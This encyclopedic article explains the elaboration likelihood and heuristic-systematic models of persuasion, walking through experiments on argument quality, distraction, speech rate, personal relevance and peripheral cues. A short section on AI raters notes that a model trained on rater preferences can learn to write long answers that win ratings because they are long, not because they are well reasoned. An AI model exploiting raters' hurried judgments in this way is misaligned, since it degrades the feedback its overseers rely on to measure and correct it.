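# Argument quality and peripheral cues in persuasion: the elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models

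## What persuasion experiments measure and what they call a strong argument

The elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model are theories of persuasion in social psychology. Starting around 1980, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the first and Shelly Chaiken developed the second. Both theories describe when people form an opinion by thinking through the arguments they are given, and when they rely on something easier to assess, such as the speaker's credentials, the length of the message or the number of points it makes.

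Both theories try to explain changes in attitude. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. If a voter thought a new tax was foolish but finds it tolerable after hearing a speech, her attitude has changed, even if she cannot recall any of the speech.

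The theories explained why decades of persuasion experiments had produced conflicting results by the 1970s. For example, Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that an expert source made a message more persuasive, Rhine and Severance found in 1970 that it made no difference, and Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt found in 1978 that the less expert source persuaded more. According to Petty and Cacioppo, nearly every variable studied raised persuasion in some situations, did nothing in others and lowered it in still others. Muzafer Sherif, one of the field's senior figures, wrote in 1977 of a "reigning confusion". Nobody had a rule for predicting which of the three results a new study would produce.

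### From learning the message to thinking about it

The most influential early account came from Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale and grew out of their work on persuasive messages during the Second World War. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, call it the message-learning approach. It broke persuasion into five steps. A person has to come across the message, pay attention to it, understand it, yield to it and remember it. Features of the source, the message and the audience mattered because they helped or hindered one of these steps. An audience that couldn't follow a fast speaker needed a clearer one, for instance, while an audience that understood the message perfectly well and still disagreed needed better arguments.

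A 1951 study by Hovland and Walter Weiss illustrates the approach. Participants read a message about atomic submarines that they believed came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. At first, the message persuaded the Oppenheimer group more. Four weeks later, the two groups held much the same views, and the *Pravda* group agreed with the message more than they had at first. Tormala and Rucker take this as a sign that learning the content had an effect separate from that of the source.

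But people can understand a message without agreeing with it. William McGuire pointed this out in 1968, when he reduced the Yale steps to two, reception and yielding. He observed that people of average intelligence changed their attitudes most. He attributed this to more intelligent readers taking in more of a message but also finding more to say against it.

From the late 1960s, Anthony Greenwald and others shifted the emphasis to the thoughts a message prompts in its recipients. On this cognitive-response view, a message persuades through those thoughts, and memory of the message matters much less. For example, two students might read that compulsory exams raised grades at another university. One thinks such an exam would make her own degree worth more, while the other thinks lecturers there probably started marking more generously. Both could pass a test on the text, yet they come away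 with opposite opinions. If this view is right, testing only what people remember doesn't measure what persuades them.

### The standard experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment that can serve as the model for most of those that followed. The participants were 145 psychology undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They read that the university was reviewing its policies and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast on campus radio. This cover story gave them a reason to listen that was unrelated to persuasion. Each student then sat in a cubicle and heard one recording over headphones. Every recording argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate, a proposal most students opposed.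 The same man read all the versions.

Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. The experimenters also varied who had supposedly written the report and how soon the exam would be introduced, and they found that argument quality mattered mainly for students whom the exam would affect. Experiments of this kind assign people to versions at random, which makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, including their earlier views on exams. A later difference in attitude that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the difference between the versions.

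After the recording, the students rated "comprehensive exams" on four nine-point scales, such as bad to good and foolish to wise, and rated their agreement with the proposal on an eleven-point scale. Petty and colleagues converted both measures to standard scores, which express each answer as a distance from the average, and averaged the two to get each student's attitude. In this literature, an attitude is usually a rating like these, made minutes after the message.

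A researcher can tell from such numbers that one group agrees more than another, but not whether the first group moved towards the proposal or the second moved away from it. That requires a control group that gives its opinion without receiving any message. Petty and colleagues asked another 18 students about the exam in a "Survey of Campus Issues", where it was the fifth of several topics. They placed it among other topics because dwelling on an issue can by itself make people's attitudes more extreme. The journal's reviewers had suggested the control group, and its data were collected about two years after the main experiment, though an earlier pilot study gave no sign that opinion on campus had shifted in between.

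The other common measure, the thought-listing task, comes from the cognitive-response view. Participants write down whatever went through their minds about the message or its subject, usually within a few minutes. Then they, or independent judges, mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The technique is also used well beyond persuasion research, and Cacioppo and colleagues (1997) reviewed it for clinical psychologists in *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content*. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a small Dutch experiment that used the task. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for an oral final exam, spent about three minutes listing thoughts and sorted the thoughts themselves. The experimenters subtracted the number of negative thoughts from the number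 of positive ones for each student. This score correlated at 0.59 with the student's attitude to the exam, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

That correlation is substantial, but it could arise either because thoughts produce attitudes or because students made up their minds first and then wrote down reasons. Thought lists are therefore weaker evidence about causes than the differences between randomly assigned groups.

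In the 1981 experiment, students had four minutes to write down as many of the arguments as they could recall, rather than their thoughts. They remembered somewhat more of the strong arguments (4.2 of the eight, on average) than of the weak ones (3.2). Within the groups, however, there was almost no correlation between how much students remembered and how much they agreed (.05 for the strong message and −.09 for the weak one). This counts against the theory that people are persuaded by what they retain, and Petty and colleagues concluded that argument quality affects persuasion more through how people evaluate the arguments than through how well they memorise them.

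### Reading an interaction

Most findings in this field are interactions, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. The following table gives invented numbers for average agreement with an exam proposal, on a scale from 1 to 11, in a study where some people read carefully and others read in a hurry.

| Invented means | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
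|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers | 8.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Hurried readers | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Argument quality makes a difference of 4.4 points among careful readers and 0.2 among hurried ones. The interaction is the gap between those two differences, 4.2 points, and the statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If a control group with no message averages 6.3, then careful readers of the strong arguments moved up by 2.2 points, those who read the weak ones moved down by the same amount, and hurried readers hardly moved.

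Three researchers could each run a sound experiment on whether careful reading makes people easier to persuade and reach different conclusions. One who used only strong arguments might find that it does, with agreement rising from 6.4 to 8.5. Another who used weak arguments might find the opposite, with agreement falling from 6.2 to 4.1. A third who used some of each might get an average of 6.3 in both groups and report no effect. This suggests why experiments that used a single message, without controlling the strength of its arguments, could contradict one another for so long, a problem that puzzled researchers in the 1970s.

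Researchers also use the difference in persuasion between strong and weak versions of a message to infer how much people thought about it. If the difference shrinks under some condition, such as noise in the room, they infer that the condition made people think less. This inference depends heavily on how the experimenters decided which arguments were strong.

### How an argument comes to count as strong

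Experimenters classify arguments as strong or weak by pretesting a large pool of arguments for the same conclusion on a separate group of people. Arguments that draw mainly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that draw mainly counterarguments go into the weak one. *A Normative and Empirical Approach* quotes the rule from Petty and Cacioppo's book, which says a strong message contains arguments such that, when people are instructed to think about the message, "the thoughts that they generate are predominantly ...". A weak message produces mostly unfavourable thoughts under the same instructions.

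The 1981 materials show the kind of argument this procedure selects. One strong argument was that a decline in students' scores on standardised achievement tests had reversed at other universities after they introduced the exam. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had to take a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic position. In general, the strong message relied on statistics and other data, while the weak one relied on quotations, personal opinions and single examples. Both messages had eight arguments and were the same length, and people in the pretest found them equally easy to follow.

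The 1986 book prints a fuller version of another strong argument for the exam. The argument is that a five-year study at Duke University found that undergraduates' grade averages had risen by 31% since the exam was introduced, against 8% at comparable universities without one. Such figures need not be real, since Petty and Cacioppo say that building strong arguments for an experiment may require fabricating information. Some of the weak arguments seem to count against the proposal, such as the claim that the exam would make students more anxious.

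On an eleven-point scale for the quality of the arguments, students in the 1981 experiment gave the strong message 8.9 and the weak one 4.5. They also rated the author of the strong message as better qualified, by 7.6 to 4.9. That gap was wider than the one the experimenters got by naming the source. Students rated the source's qualifications at 6.8 when the report was said to come from a national commission under a Princeton professor, and at 5.7 when it was said to come from a high-school class. The experiment set out to vary argument quality and source expertise separately, but listeners evidently judge speakers by their arguments as well as the other way round, so the two were not quite separate in their minds.

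Petty and Cacioppo also use the word "argument" broadly, to mean any information in a message that helps a particular person judge the merits of what is offered, and people differ in what they care about. They cite studies in which Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono showed people advertisements for products such as a mint-flavoured coffee. Some advertisements promised a cosy evening, while others described the flavours. People who care a lot about the impression they make on others were willing to pay more for products with the first kind of advertisement, and people who care less about it were willing to pay more for those with the second. Petty and Cacioppo count both groups as weighing the merits, because image was part of what the first group wanted from a coffee, which made the promise of a cosy evening an argument for them.

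These experiments define an argument's quality by its effect on readers. An argument can count as strong even if it contains a fallacy, as long as the people in the pretest fail to spot it, and a sound proof that bores or annoys them counts as weak. Critics have objected that this makes one of the theory's main predictions true by definition. The definition is still practical, because it lets experimenters produce a reliable difference without first settling what makes reasoning good.

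### Raters and AI rationales

Companies that develop AI models pay raters to judge the models' answers, which often include written reasoning. In a preference rating, the rater picks the best of two or more answers to the same question. Developers can use many such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour long answers over well-reasoned ones, the model can learn to write long answers. Raters may also have little time. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models and whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.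 Google replied, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that its raters' feedback helps measure how well its systems work and does not directly affect its models. Even for measurement, the ratings are useful only as far as they track the quality of the answers, and a rater with 15 minutes may have to rely on whatever is quickest to judge.

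## Distraction and limited time to think (from 1964)

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played a speech attacking college fraternities to fraternity members and other students. Some watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same soundtrack over an amusing, unrelated short film about a painter. On the message-learning account, the unrelated film should have made the speech less persuasive, because distracted listeners take in less of what they hear. But fraternity members who watched the painter tended to come away more hostile to fraternities than those who watched the speaker. Nonmembers showed no such difference.

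Festinger and Maccoby proposed that people silently argue back when they hear their own side attacked, and that watching the painter took up the attention they needed to do so. Robert Osterhouse and Timothy Brock tested this more directly in 1970. Their students heard a case for raising tuition fees while calling out which lights on a panel were flashing. The faster the lights flashed, the more the students agreed with the speech and the fewer counterarguments they listed afterwards.

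A rival explanation came from Festinger's own theory of cognitive dissonance. According to that theory, people dislike noticing that their actions and beliefs conflict, so they adjust one to fit the other. A student who has strained to follow a speech through flashing lights can justify the effort by deciding that the speech was worth hearing. The thought lists could not rule this out, since the change of opinion may have come first. In a 1973 review, Robert Baron, Penny Baron and Norman Miller argued that effort justification fitted the existing experiments about as well as lost counterarguments did.

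### Setting the two explanations against each other

Those experiments had mostly used messages that the audience wanted to dispute, and both explanations predict that distraction makes such messages more persuasive. Their predictions differ when the arguments are strong. If distraction works by disrupting thought, it should remove whatever thoughts a person would otherwise have had. These are mostly objections when the arguments are weak, so agreement should rise, but mostly favourable when the arguments are strong, so agreement should fall. Effort justification predicts that agreement should rise in both cases, because listening through a distraction takes effort regardless of the quality of the arguments.

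Petty, Gary Wells and Brock ran this test in 1976. In their first experiment, students listened over headphones to an unwelcome proposal to raise tuition fees, backed by either weak arguments, which were easy to rebut, or strong ones, which were hard to rebut. Meanwhile they watched a screen and noted in which quarter of it an X appeared. One group saw no Xs, and the other three saw them at a low, medium or high rate. As the Xs came faster, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. The second experiment used a welcome proposal, to halve tuition fees, and compared only low and medium distraction. The interaction was the same. The thoughts students listed broadly followed their attitudes. Distraction reduced the counterarguments they wrote about the weak message, and in the second experiment it tended to reduce their favourable thoughts about the strong one.

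Effort justification can't explain why distraction made the strong message less persuasive. The second experiment also shows that Festinger and Maccoby's account was too narrow. Distraction interferes with people's defence of an opinion under attack, but it can also stop them from noticing good arguments for something they would like.

The second experiment varied no peripheral cue, so the smaller gap between strong and weak arguments doesn't show what the distracted students relied on instead of the arguments. Textbooks tend to go further and conclude that distraction switched people to the peripheral route. The caption to a figure in Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* says that being "highly distracted" had this effect in the experiment, although the distraction was the medium level.

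*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Tetlock's master's-era thesis from the same year at the University of British Columbia, found no effect of distraction on comprehension, attitudes or listed thoughts, whether the distracting task took little effort or a lot. The messages attacked cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear anyone dispute them. Tetlock counted the result against effort justification, which predicts more agreement after more effort, and in favour of disruption, since people who have never had to defend a belief may have few counterarguments for distraction to disrupt. But some participants had read a refutation of the attack beforehand and did produce more counterarguments, and distraction apparently didn't reduce those either. The two experiments had only a hundred participants in total, so the simplest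 explanation may be that the study was too small or its distractions too mild.

The elaboration likelihood model incorporated the disruption account. In *The Ability to Elaborate in a Relatively Objective Manner*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) group distraction with message repetition and bodily posture as variables that affect thinking in a "relatively objective" way. Such variables change how much people think without pushing their thoughts towards one conclusion. In the model, distraction lowers a person's ability to elaborate, as a lack of background knowledge can, but does not affect motivation.

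### What distracted readers still manage to do

Distraction might disrupt thought by keeping a person from taking in the arguments, from judging them, or from combining the individual judgments. Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, tried to find out which step fails.

In their first experiment, 83 students wrote a letter about something that had made them either very happy or very angry, and drank cola in the happy condition or bitter tonic water in the angry one. They then read a newsletter of about 650 words that gave four strong or four weak arguments for comprehensive exams. They had five minutes and were told to read the text only once. A tape of café noise played in the background, and in half the conditions it included a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student. The students'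 mood had nothing to do with exams, so it could serve as a peripheral cue.

Afterwards the students rated how likely each claimed consequence of the exams was and how much they would like it, as well as their attitude towards voting for the exams. Albarracin and Wyer compared these ratings with a standard formula from attitude research:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Here b is how likely the person thinks a consequence is, from 0 to 10, and e is how desirable it seems, from −5 to +5. Suppose a student rates the likelihood of higher starting salaries at 7 and their desirability at +4. That adds 28 to her predicted attitude. If she also thinks extra work is almost certain, at 9, and mildly unpleasant, at −3, that subtracts 27, leaving her predicted attitude close to neutral.

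On a scale from −5 to +5, attitudes were 2.61 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones among undistracted readers, but only 0.62 points higher among distracted ones. Strong arguments also raised ratings of how likely the consequences were, by 2.08 points without the distracting conversation and 2.10 with it. So the distracted students had read the arguments and could tell a plausible consequence from an implausible one, but they seem not to have combined those judgments into an opinion of the exams. Multiplying likelihood by desirability, as the formula requires, explained an extra 6% of the variation in attitudes among undistracted students and practically none among distracted ones.

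Mood influenced the distracted students more. Those in a good mood were 1.79 points more favourable than those in a bad mood, while among undistracted students the difference ran slightly the other way, at −0.73. The 1976 experiments lacked this evidence about cues. Each combination of conditions had only 8 to 13 students, so the exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight.

### Time to read and time to think

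Distraction differs from hurry, although the two are often treated as interchangeable. A reader in a hurry may not have time to finish the text, or may finish it with no time left to think it over. A distracted reader may have plenty of time but spend her attention on another task. Xs on a screen and conversations in a café impose only this last limit.

Albarracin and Wyer came close to isolating the effect of time to think. In another experiment, with 164 students, they repeated their first but allowed ten minutes with the newsletter instead of five. The table shows how much more persuasive strong arguments were than weak ones, in points on the attitude scale.

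| Time with the newsletter | No conversation | Loud conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61 | 0.62 |
| 10 minutes | 1.05 | 1.10 |

When readers had ten minutes, distraction no longer changed the effect of argument strength. Albarracin and Wyer concluded that the extra time had let distracted readers finish forming their attitudes, but the table only partly supports this. The effect of argument strength rose from 0.62 to 1.10 among distracted readers, but it fell by more, from 2.61 to 1.05, among undistracted readers. The two groups converged mainly because, with more time, argument strength mattered less to people who could already concentrate.

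Albarracin and Wyer suggest an explanation for that fall too, which is that readers with ten quiet minutes may have drawn more on their own thoughts and less on the newsletter. When similar students had been asked what came to mind about comprehensive exams, the seven most common thoughts were all drawbacks that the newsletter left out, such as the extra work. If so, a smaller gap between strong and weak arguments doesn't always mean that people thought less, because they may have been thinking about something other than the arguments. The fall could also be an accident of sampling, since the five-minute and ten-minute groups took part in separate experiments and students were not randomly assigned between them.

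Even the shorter time, five minutes, was enough to read the 657 words, since that requires only about 130 words a minute, which is slower than ordinary conversation. The extra five minutes therefore mostly gave the students time to think, although they still had the text in front of them. None of the experiments described here varied the pause between the end of a message and the request for an opinion, so the effect of shortening that pause is an inference.

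Diane Mackie and Leila Worth randomised reading time in a 1989 study of mood. Students read strong or weak arguments either for a fixed, limited time or for as long as they liked. Those in a good mood distinguished strong arguments from weak ones only when they had unlimited time, while those in a neutral mood did so even under the time limit. The limit therefore made students insensitive to argument quality only in combination with a good mood, which was already interfering with careful reading.

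### Messages that go by too fast

Listeners can't slow down at a difficult sentence as readers can, so speech rate is a convenient way to control the pace, and researchers have used it more than reading deadlines. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and cites a 1986 study in which Danny Moore and others compressed recordings to make them faster. Fast speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, the same pattern that Petty, Wells and Brock had produced with Xs on a screen.

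Fast speech can also make a speaker seem more credible. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, compared 180 with 220 words a minute, using strong and weak arguments on issues of moderate or high personal relevance. Faster speech reduced the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments at both levels of relevance. When relevance was moderate, it also raised agreement overall, because listeners found the fast speaker more credible. Both effects make a weak message more persuasive, since listeners miss its flaws and trust the speaker more, but they work against each other when the message is strong. An experiment that used only strong arguments could therefore easily find that speed made no difference.

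It is less clear that fast speech stops people from recognising a good argument. In *Credibility and Argument Strength*, a master's thesis, Bunker (1994) played students a case for changing the university calendar, read by a man or a woman at 150 or 225 words a minute. The students rated the strong version 13 to 14 points higher than the weak one for both speakers at both speeds. Similarly, with the café conversation, people could still judge the arguments when asked to. The increase in speed in Bunker's study may also have been too small, at least for the man, whose faster recording sounded hardly any faster to listeners.

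Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds and found the most scrutiny at an intermediate speed rather than the slowest, so lack of time does not fully explain the effect of speed. In their first experiment, 332 Canadian students heard a woman argue for a scheme in which students would work part-time for the university in return for lower fees. Software set her voice to 113, 148, 192 or 197 words a minute without altering its pitch. Argument quality accounted for about 3% of the variation in attitudes at the slowest speed, 15% at the next, then 10% and 6% at the two fastest (these partial figures exclude variation due to the other factors). Guyer and colleagues suggest that very slow speech bores or tires listeners and that very fast speech is too quick for them to keep up with.

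The slow end of that curve is easier to believe than the fast end. The two fastest recordings differed by only five words a minute, which seems too little to explain a drop from 10% to 6%, and both were well below Smith and Shaffer's fast rate of 220 words a minute. However, Guyer and colleagues do report the same general curve across six studies with 3,958 participants. The result at 113 words a minute is hard to reconcile with any account that equates time with thought, because those listeners had the most time per argument in the experiment but were the least affected by argument quality.

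## Personal relevance and the elaboration likelihood model (1979–1986)

Distraction limits people's ability to think about a message. In their best-known experiments, Petty and Cacioppo studied people who were able to think about a message but might not want to. They varied this motivation by changing the message's personal relevance, meaning how much the issue would affect the recipient. Many of the original papers call personal relevance "involvement".

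The model began with the question of why some changes in attitude last longer than others. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* recounts that Petty and Cacioppo reviewed the research on this in the late 1970s and concluded that its many theories described two kinds of persuasion. On what they called the central route, people change their minds because they have considered the merits of a message. On the peripheral route, a simple feature of the situation, such as an attractive speaker, changes their attitude without any examination of the arguments. Changes made through the central route seemed to last longer. Petty and Cacioppo then needed to find out when each kind of persuasion occurs.

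According to Sherif's social judgment theory, people who care about an issue find more positions unacceptable, so they are harder to persuade. In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo proposed instead that personal relevance makes people think more about a message, which can raise or lower agreement depending on how strong they find its arguments. In their studies, people's thoughts about a message corresponded more closely to their agreement with it when the issue was important to them.

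This left open what people do when an issue doesn't concern them. Chaiken (1980) had people read two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable source. The number of arguments had more effect on involved readers, and the source had more effect on uninvolved ones. Petty and colleagues thought this suggestive but not conclusive, because the involved readers might have used the number of arguments as another cue, without weighing any of them. A better test would keep the number of arguments the same and vary their quality, which should make no difference unless people think about the arguments.

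### An exam next year or in ten years

Personal relevance is hard to vary on its own. People who care about an issue usually know more about it and hold more extreme views, and two issues that differ in importance also differ in other ways. In 1968, Robert Apsler and David Sears avoided this problem by giving students the same proposal for a change in university rules but telling some that it would take effect while they were still enrolled and others that it would take effect after they had left.

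The 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams used the same device. Students read that the university's chancellor wanted recommendations for changes to be made either the following year or in ten years. They then heard the strong or the weak case for the exam, attributed to either the expert source (the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education) or the high-school class. The table shows the average attitude of each of the eight groups as a standard score, with higher scores being more favourable. The control group averaged −0.18.

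| Source and arguments | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, strong | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Commission, weak | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| High-school class, strong | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| High-school class, weak | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 when the exam was due next year and by 0.3 when it was ten years away. But the commission's advantage over the high-school class was larger for the distant exam, at 0.7, than for next year's, at 0.1.

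Both interactions were statistically significant by the usual standard, but the second only barely. The test uses a statistic called F, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. In an experiment of this size, chance alone would produce an F above 3.91 about one time in twenty. The interaction of relevance with argument quality had F(1,137) = 6.05. The interaction of relevance with expertise had F(1,137) = 3.92 and accounted for just under 3% of the variation in attitudes not explained by other effects. The experiment therefore gives fair support to the claim that relevance makes arguments matter more, and much weaker support to the claim that it makes cues matter less.

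The results for individual groups differ slightly from the averages. Among students who expected the exam in ten years, the commission's name clearly made only the weak arguments more persuasive. Its advantage with strong arguments was 0.52, which could easily have been chance. Only two groups differed reliably from the control group, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam due the next year. Weak arguments from the high-school class seemed to make students less favorable to the exam, but the effect was too small to rule out chance.

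The relevance manipulation was also milder than the labels "high" and "low" suggest. Petty and colleagues asked students how likely the university was to introduce the exam while they were enrolled. On a scale from 1 to 11, the average answer was 5.5 in the next-year condition and 2.7 in the ten-year condition, so even the "high relevance" students were far from sure that they would take the exam.

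The experimenters did not directly measure how much the students thought, and those in the high-relevance condition remembered no more of the arguments than the others did. The conclusion that relevance made them think harder is based on the larger effect of argument quality in that condition. Separate evidence of extra thought would make it more convincing.

### Razors and famous athletes

Petty and Cacioppo's first attempt to extend the result to advertising, in 1980, had only partly succeeded. They varied the arguments in a shampoo advertisement and the looks of the people endorsing it. As they expected, argument quality mattered more when the shampoo was soon to go on sale locally, but the endorsers' looks mattered equally either way. They suggested afterwards that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. This is plausible, but the model would be impossible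 to refute if researchers could reclassify any cue as an argument after seeing the results.

For the next study, they therefore chose a cue that most people in a pretest considered irrelevant to the product's merits. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) reported how 160 Missouri students responded to a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Students in the high-relevance condition expected to choose a razor as a gift for taking part and read that Edge would soon be on trial sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that the razor was on trial only on the East Coast.

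The strong version of the advertisement included claims that the razor had a ribbed handle to prevent slipping and gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version included claims that it floated and came in various colours. The endorsers were either two well-liked sports stars (a golfer and a tennis player) or ordinary-looking residents of Bakersfield, California. Students rated the razor on a scale from −4 to +4.

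| Endorsers and arguments | High relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes, strong | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Athletes, weak | −1.36 | 1.21 |
| Ordinary people, strong | 1.98 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary people, weak | −1.10 | −0.12 |

Strong arguments raised ratings by 3.1 points among students who expected to choose a razor (high relevance) and by 0.9 points among those who didn't (low relevance). The athletes raised ratings by 1.1 points in the low-relevance condition but made no reliable difference in the high-relevance condition. The interactions of relevance with argument quality, F(1,148) = 18.47, and with endorser, F(1,148) = 5.94, were both clearer than in the 1981 experiment, so this experiment is better evidence that cues lose influence as relevance rises.

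An anonymous reviewer suggested that the task might have overloaded the students, leaving those who studied the arguments with no attention left for the endorsers. Petty and colleagues replied that students worked through the booklet at their own pace, and that those in the high-relevance condition recognised the athletes and liked them at least as much as the others did. The high-relevance students had evidently noticed the cue, but it did not affect their opinion of the razor.

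Students also rated how likely they were to buy the razor, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely). The average was 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones, and argument quality again mattered more under high relevance (F(1,152) = 4.25). The athletes had no significant effect on this measure, although they made students in the low-relevance condition like the razor more. They also seem to have drawn attention away from the brand. In the low-relevance condition, more students remembered seeing a razor advertisement when it featured athletes (75% against 52%), but fewer could pick out the name Edge from a list of seven brands (70% against 85%).

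This study, though, provided no better direct record of thinking than the first. Students listed barely one thought each about the razor, and nothing the experimenters varied, including relevance, affected the number. Petty and colleagues blamed the delay, since students listed their thoughts only after looking through all twelve advertisements.

### The seven postulates

By 1986 Petty and Cacioppo had turned the two routes into a set of general principles, which appear as seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. In plain words, they are:

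1. People want their attitudes to be correct.
2. How much they are willing and able to think about a message, and in what way, depends on the person and the situation.
3. A variable can change attitudes by acting as an argument, by acting as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much people think or which way their thoughts lean. The same variable may do different things in different situations.
4. Some variables make people examine arguments more or less closely without favouring either side. Closer examination makes good arguments look better and bad ones look worse.
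5. Other variables tilt people's thoughts towards or away from the message.
6. As people become less willing or able to examine the arguments, peripheral cues matter relatively more. As they examine the arguments more closely, cues matter relatively less.
7. Attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about the arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later attacks better than changes that come mostly from cues.

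The razor and exam experiments mainly concern postulates 2, 4 and 6. Many of the model's predictions depend on whether people are both willing and able to think, as the second postulate requires. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of someone who hears the Secretary of the Treasury propose a tax reform. She could read up on it, consult a lawyer and work out her own taxes under the new system, or she could accept it because she trusts the secretary. She will probably do little of that work if she has the skill to judge the reform but no interest in it. If she cares a great deal but can't follow the details, she may have to rely on the secretary's credibility.

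People who ignored a message's arguments at first may think them over later, once the issue starts to affect them, but they then have to rely on what they remember. If they remember mostly the arguments on their own side, or the weakest ones on the other, their thinking will be biased.

### A continuum with two named ends

Popular summaries of the model often say that a person takes either the central or the peripheral route, and the book's flow chart is easy to read that way. Its first two questions are whether the recipient is motivated to think about the message and whether she is able to. If she is both, and her thoughts are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, they change her attitude, provided she adopts and stores them. Otherwise, the next question is whether a peripheral cue is present. If one is, her attitude may shift temporarily, and if not, she keeps her original attitude.

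In the text, however, Petty and Cacioppo describe elaboration as a continuum. It runs from recipients who give the arguments no thought to those who think through every one and fit the results into what they already believe about the subject. "Central" and "peripheral" describe the typical processes at the two ends, and most people in most situations fall somewhere between them. Petty and Cacioppo therefore write in their sixth postulate that cues matter *relatively* more or less, so cues and arguments can both affect the same judgment.

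In the razor study, students who did not expect to choose a razor rated it about 1.1 points higher when athletes endorsed it and about 0.9 points higher when the arguments were strong. Both effects were statistically reliable. These students gave the arguments less weight than the high-relevance students did, but still used them. Group averages can't show whether each student combined the two or whether some went by the athletes and others by the arguments. Neither possibility fits the claim that low relevance puts everyone on the peripheral route.

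The continuum measures how much people think about the merits of a position, rather than their total mental effort. For example, a listener might agree with a politician who argues against his own interests because she infers that he must be sincere. This inference takes some thought, but Petty and Cacioppo still class it as peripheral because it concerns the politician's motives rather than the merits of his proposal.

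### Why considered attitudes should last

Petty and Cacioppo explain the seventh postulate mainly by the effect of thinking on memory. A person who weighs arguments compares each one with what she already knows about the subject. This repeated use of her knowledge connects her opinion to a set of reasons and makes both easier to recall. She is then more likely to give the same opinion a month later, to have replies ready when someone attacks it, and to think of it when she has to act. A person who agreed because the speaker was an expert may have used her knowledge of the subject only once, to attach the expert's view to it.

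They add that people may know when they have thought hard about something and be more confident in the resulting attitude. The prediction is a comparison between people whose attitudes changed by the same amount after the same message. It doesn't rule out lasting effects from cues, since advertisers and political campaigns can maintain an attitude by repeating the cue.

The razor study offers one test of the claim about behaviour, though it measured intentions to buy the razor on a questionnaire rather than actual purchases. Attitudes to the razor correlated with these intentions at 0.59 in the high-relevance condition and at 0.36 in the low-relevance condition. The difference is in the predicted direction but falls just short of the usual .05 standard of significance (p < .07). The correlations may also differ partly because argument quality shifted both attitudes and intentions more in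 the high-relevance condition, which would raise the correlation there.

Surveys cover more people than experiments but provide weaker evidence about causes. Verplanken (1989), in *Involvement and Need for Cognition as Moderators of Beliefs-Attitude-Intention Consistency*, questioned 2,439 Dutch residents about generating electricity from nuclear energy and from coal. For both, the link between attitudes and intentions varied with how involved people were and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. But people who care about nuclear power differ from those who don't in many other ways, including how long they have held their opinions.

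There is some experimental evidence that attitudes formed through careful thought last. Chaiken found that changes of opinion lasted longer when they came from the content of the message rather than its source. In the field experiment described in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, how long attitudes lasted was related to how much people enjoyed thinking, a trait the researchers could not assign.

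The role of confidence is less certain. In a thesis at Queen's University, Lindenberger tried to separate how much people had thought from how much they believed they had thought, to see which made them resist persuasion. The studies found no clear evidence that either had an effect of its own, and the marginal effects of believing one had thought a lot were the opposite of what was predicted. Lindenberger acknowledges that the manipulations may have been too weak, so the question remains open.

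### Careful thought and correct conclusions

The central route does not necessarily lead to the truth. The first postulate is that people want to be correct, but by "correct" Petty and Cacioppo mean correct by the person's own standards. They also write that seeking the truth "does not ensure that the person will come to the truth".

Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what she remembers of the subject, while the other hasn't and relies on rules such as "the first answer is seldom right". He may read and understand every question, but he answers using his knowledge of exams in general. Petty and Cacioppo expect the first student to be right more often, though she can still misremember a fact or reason badly from it.

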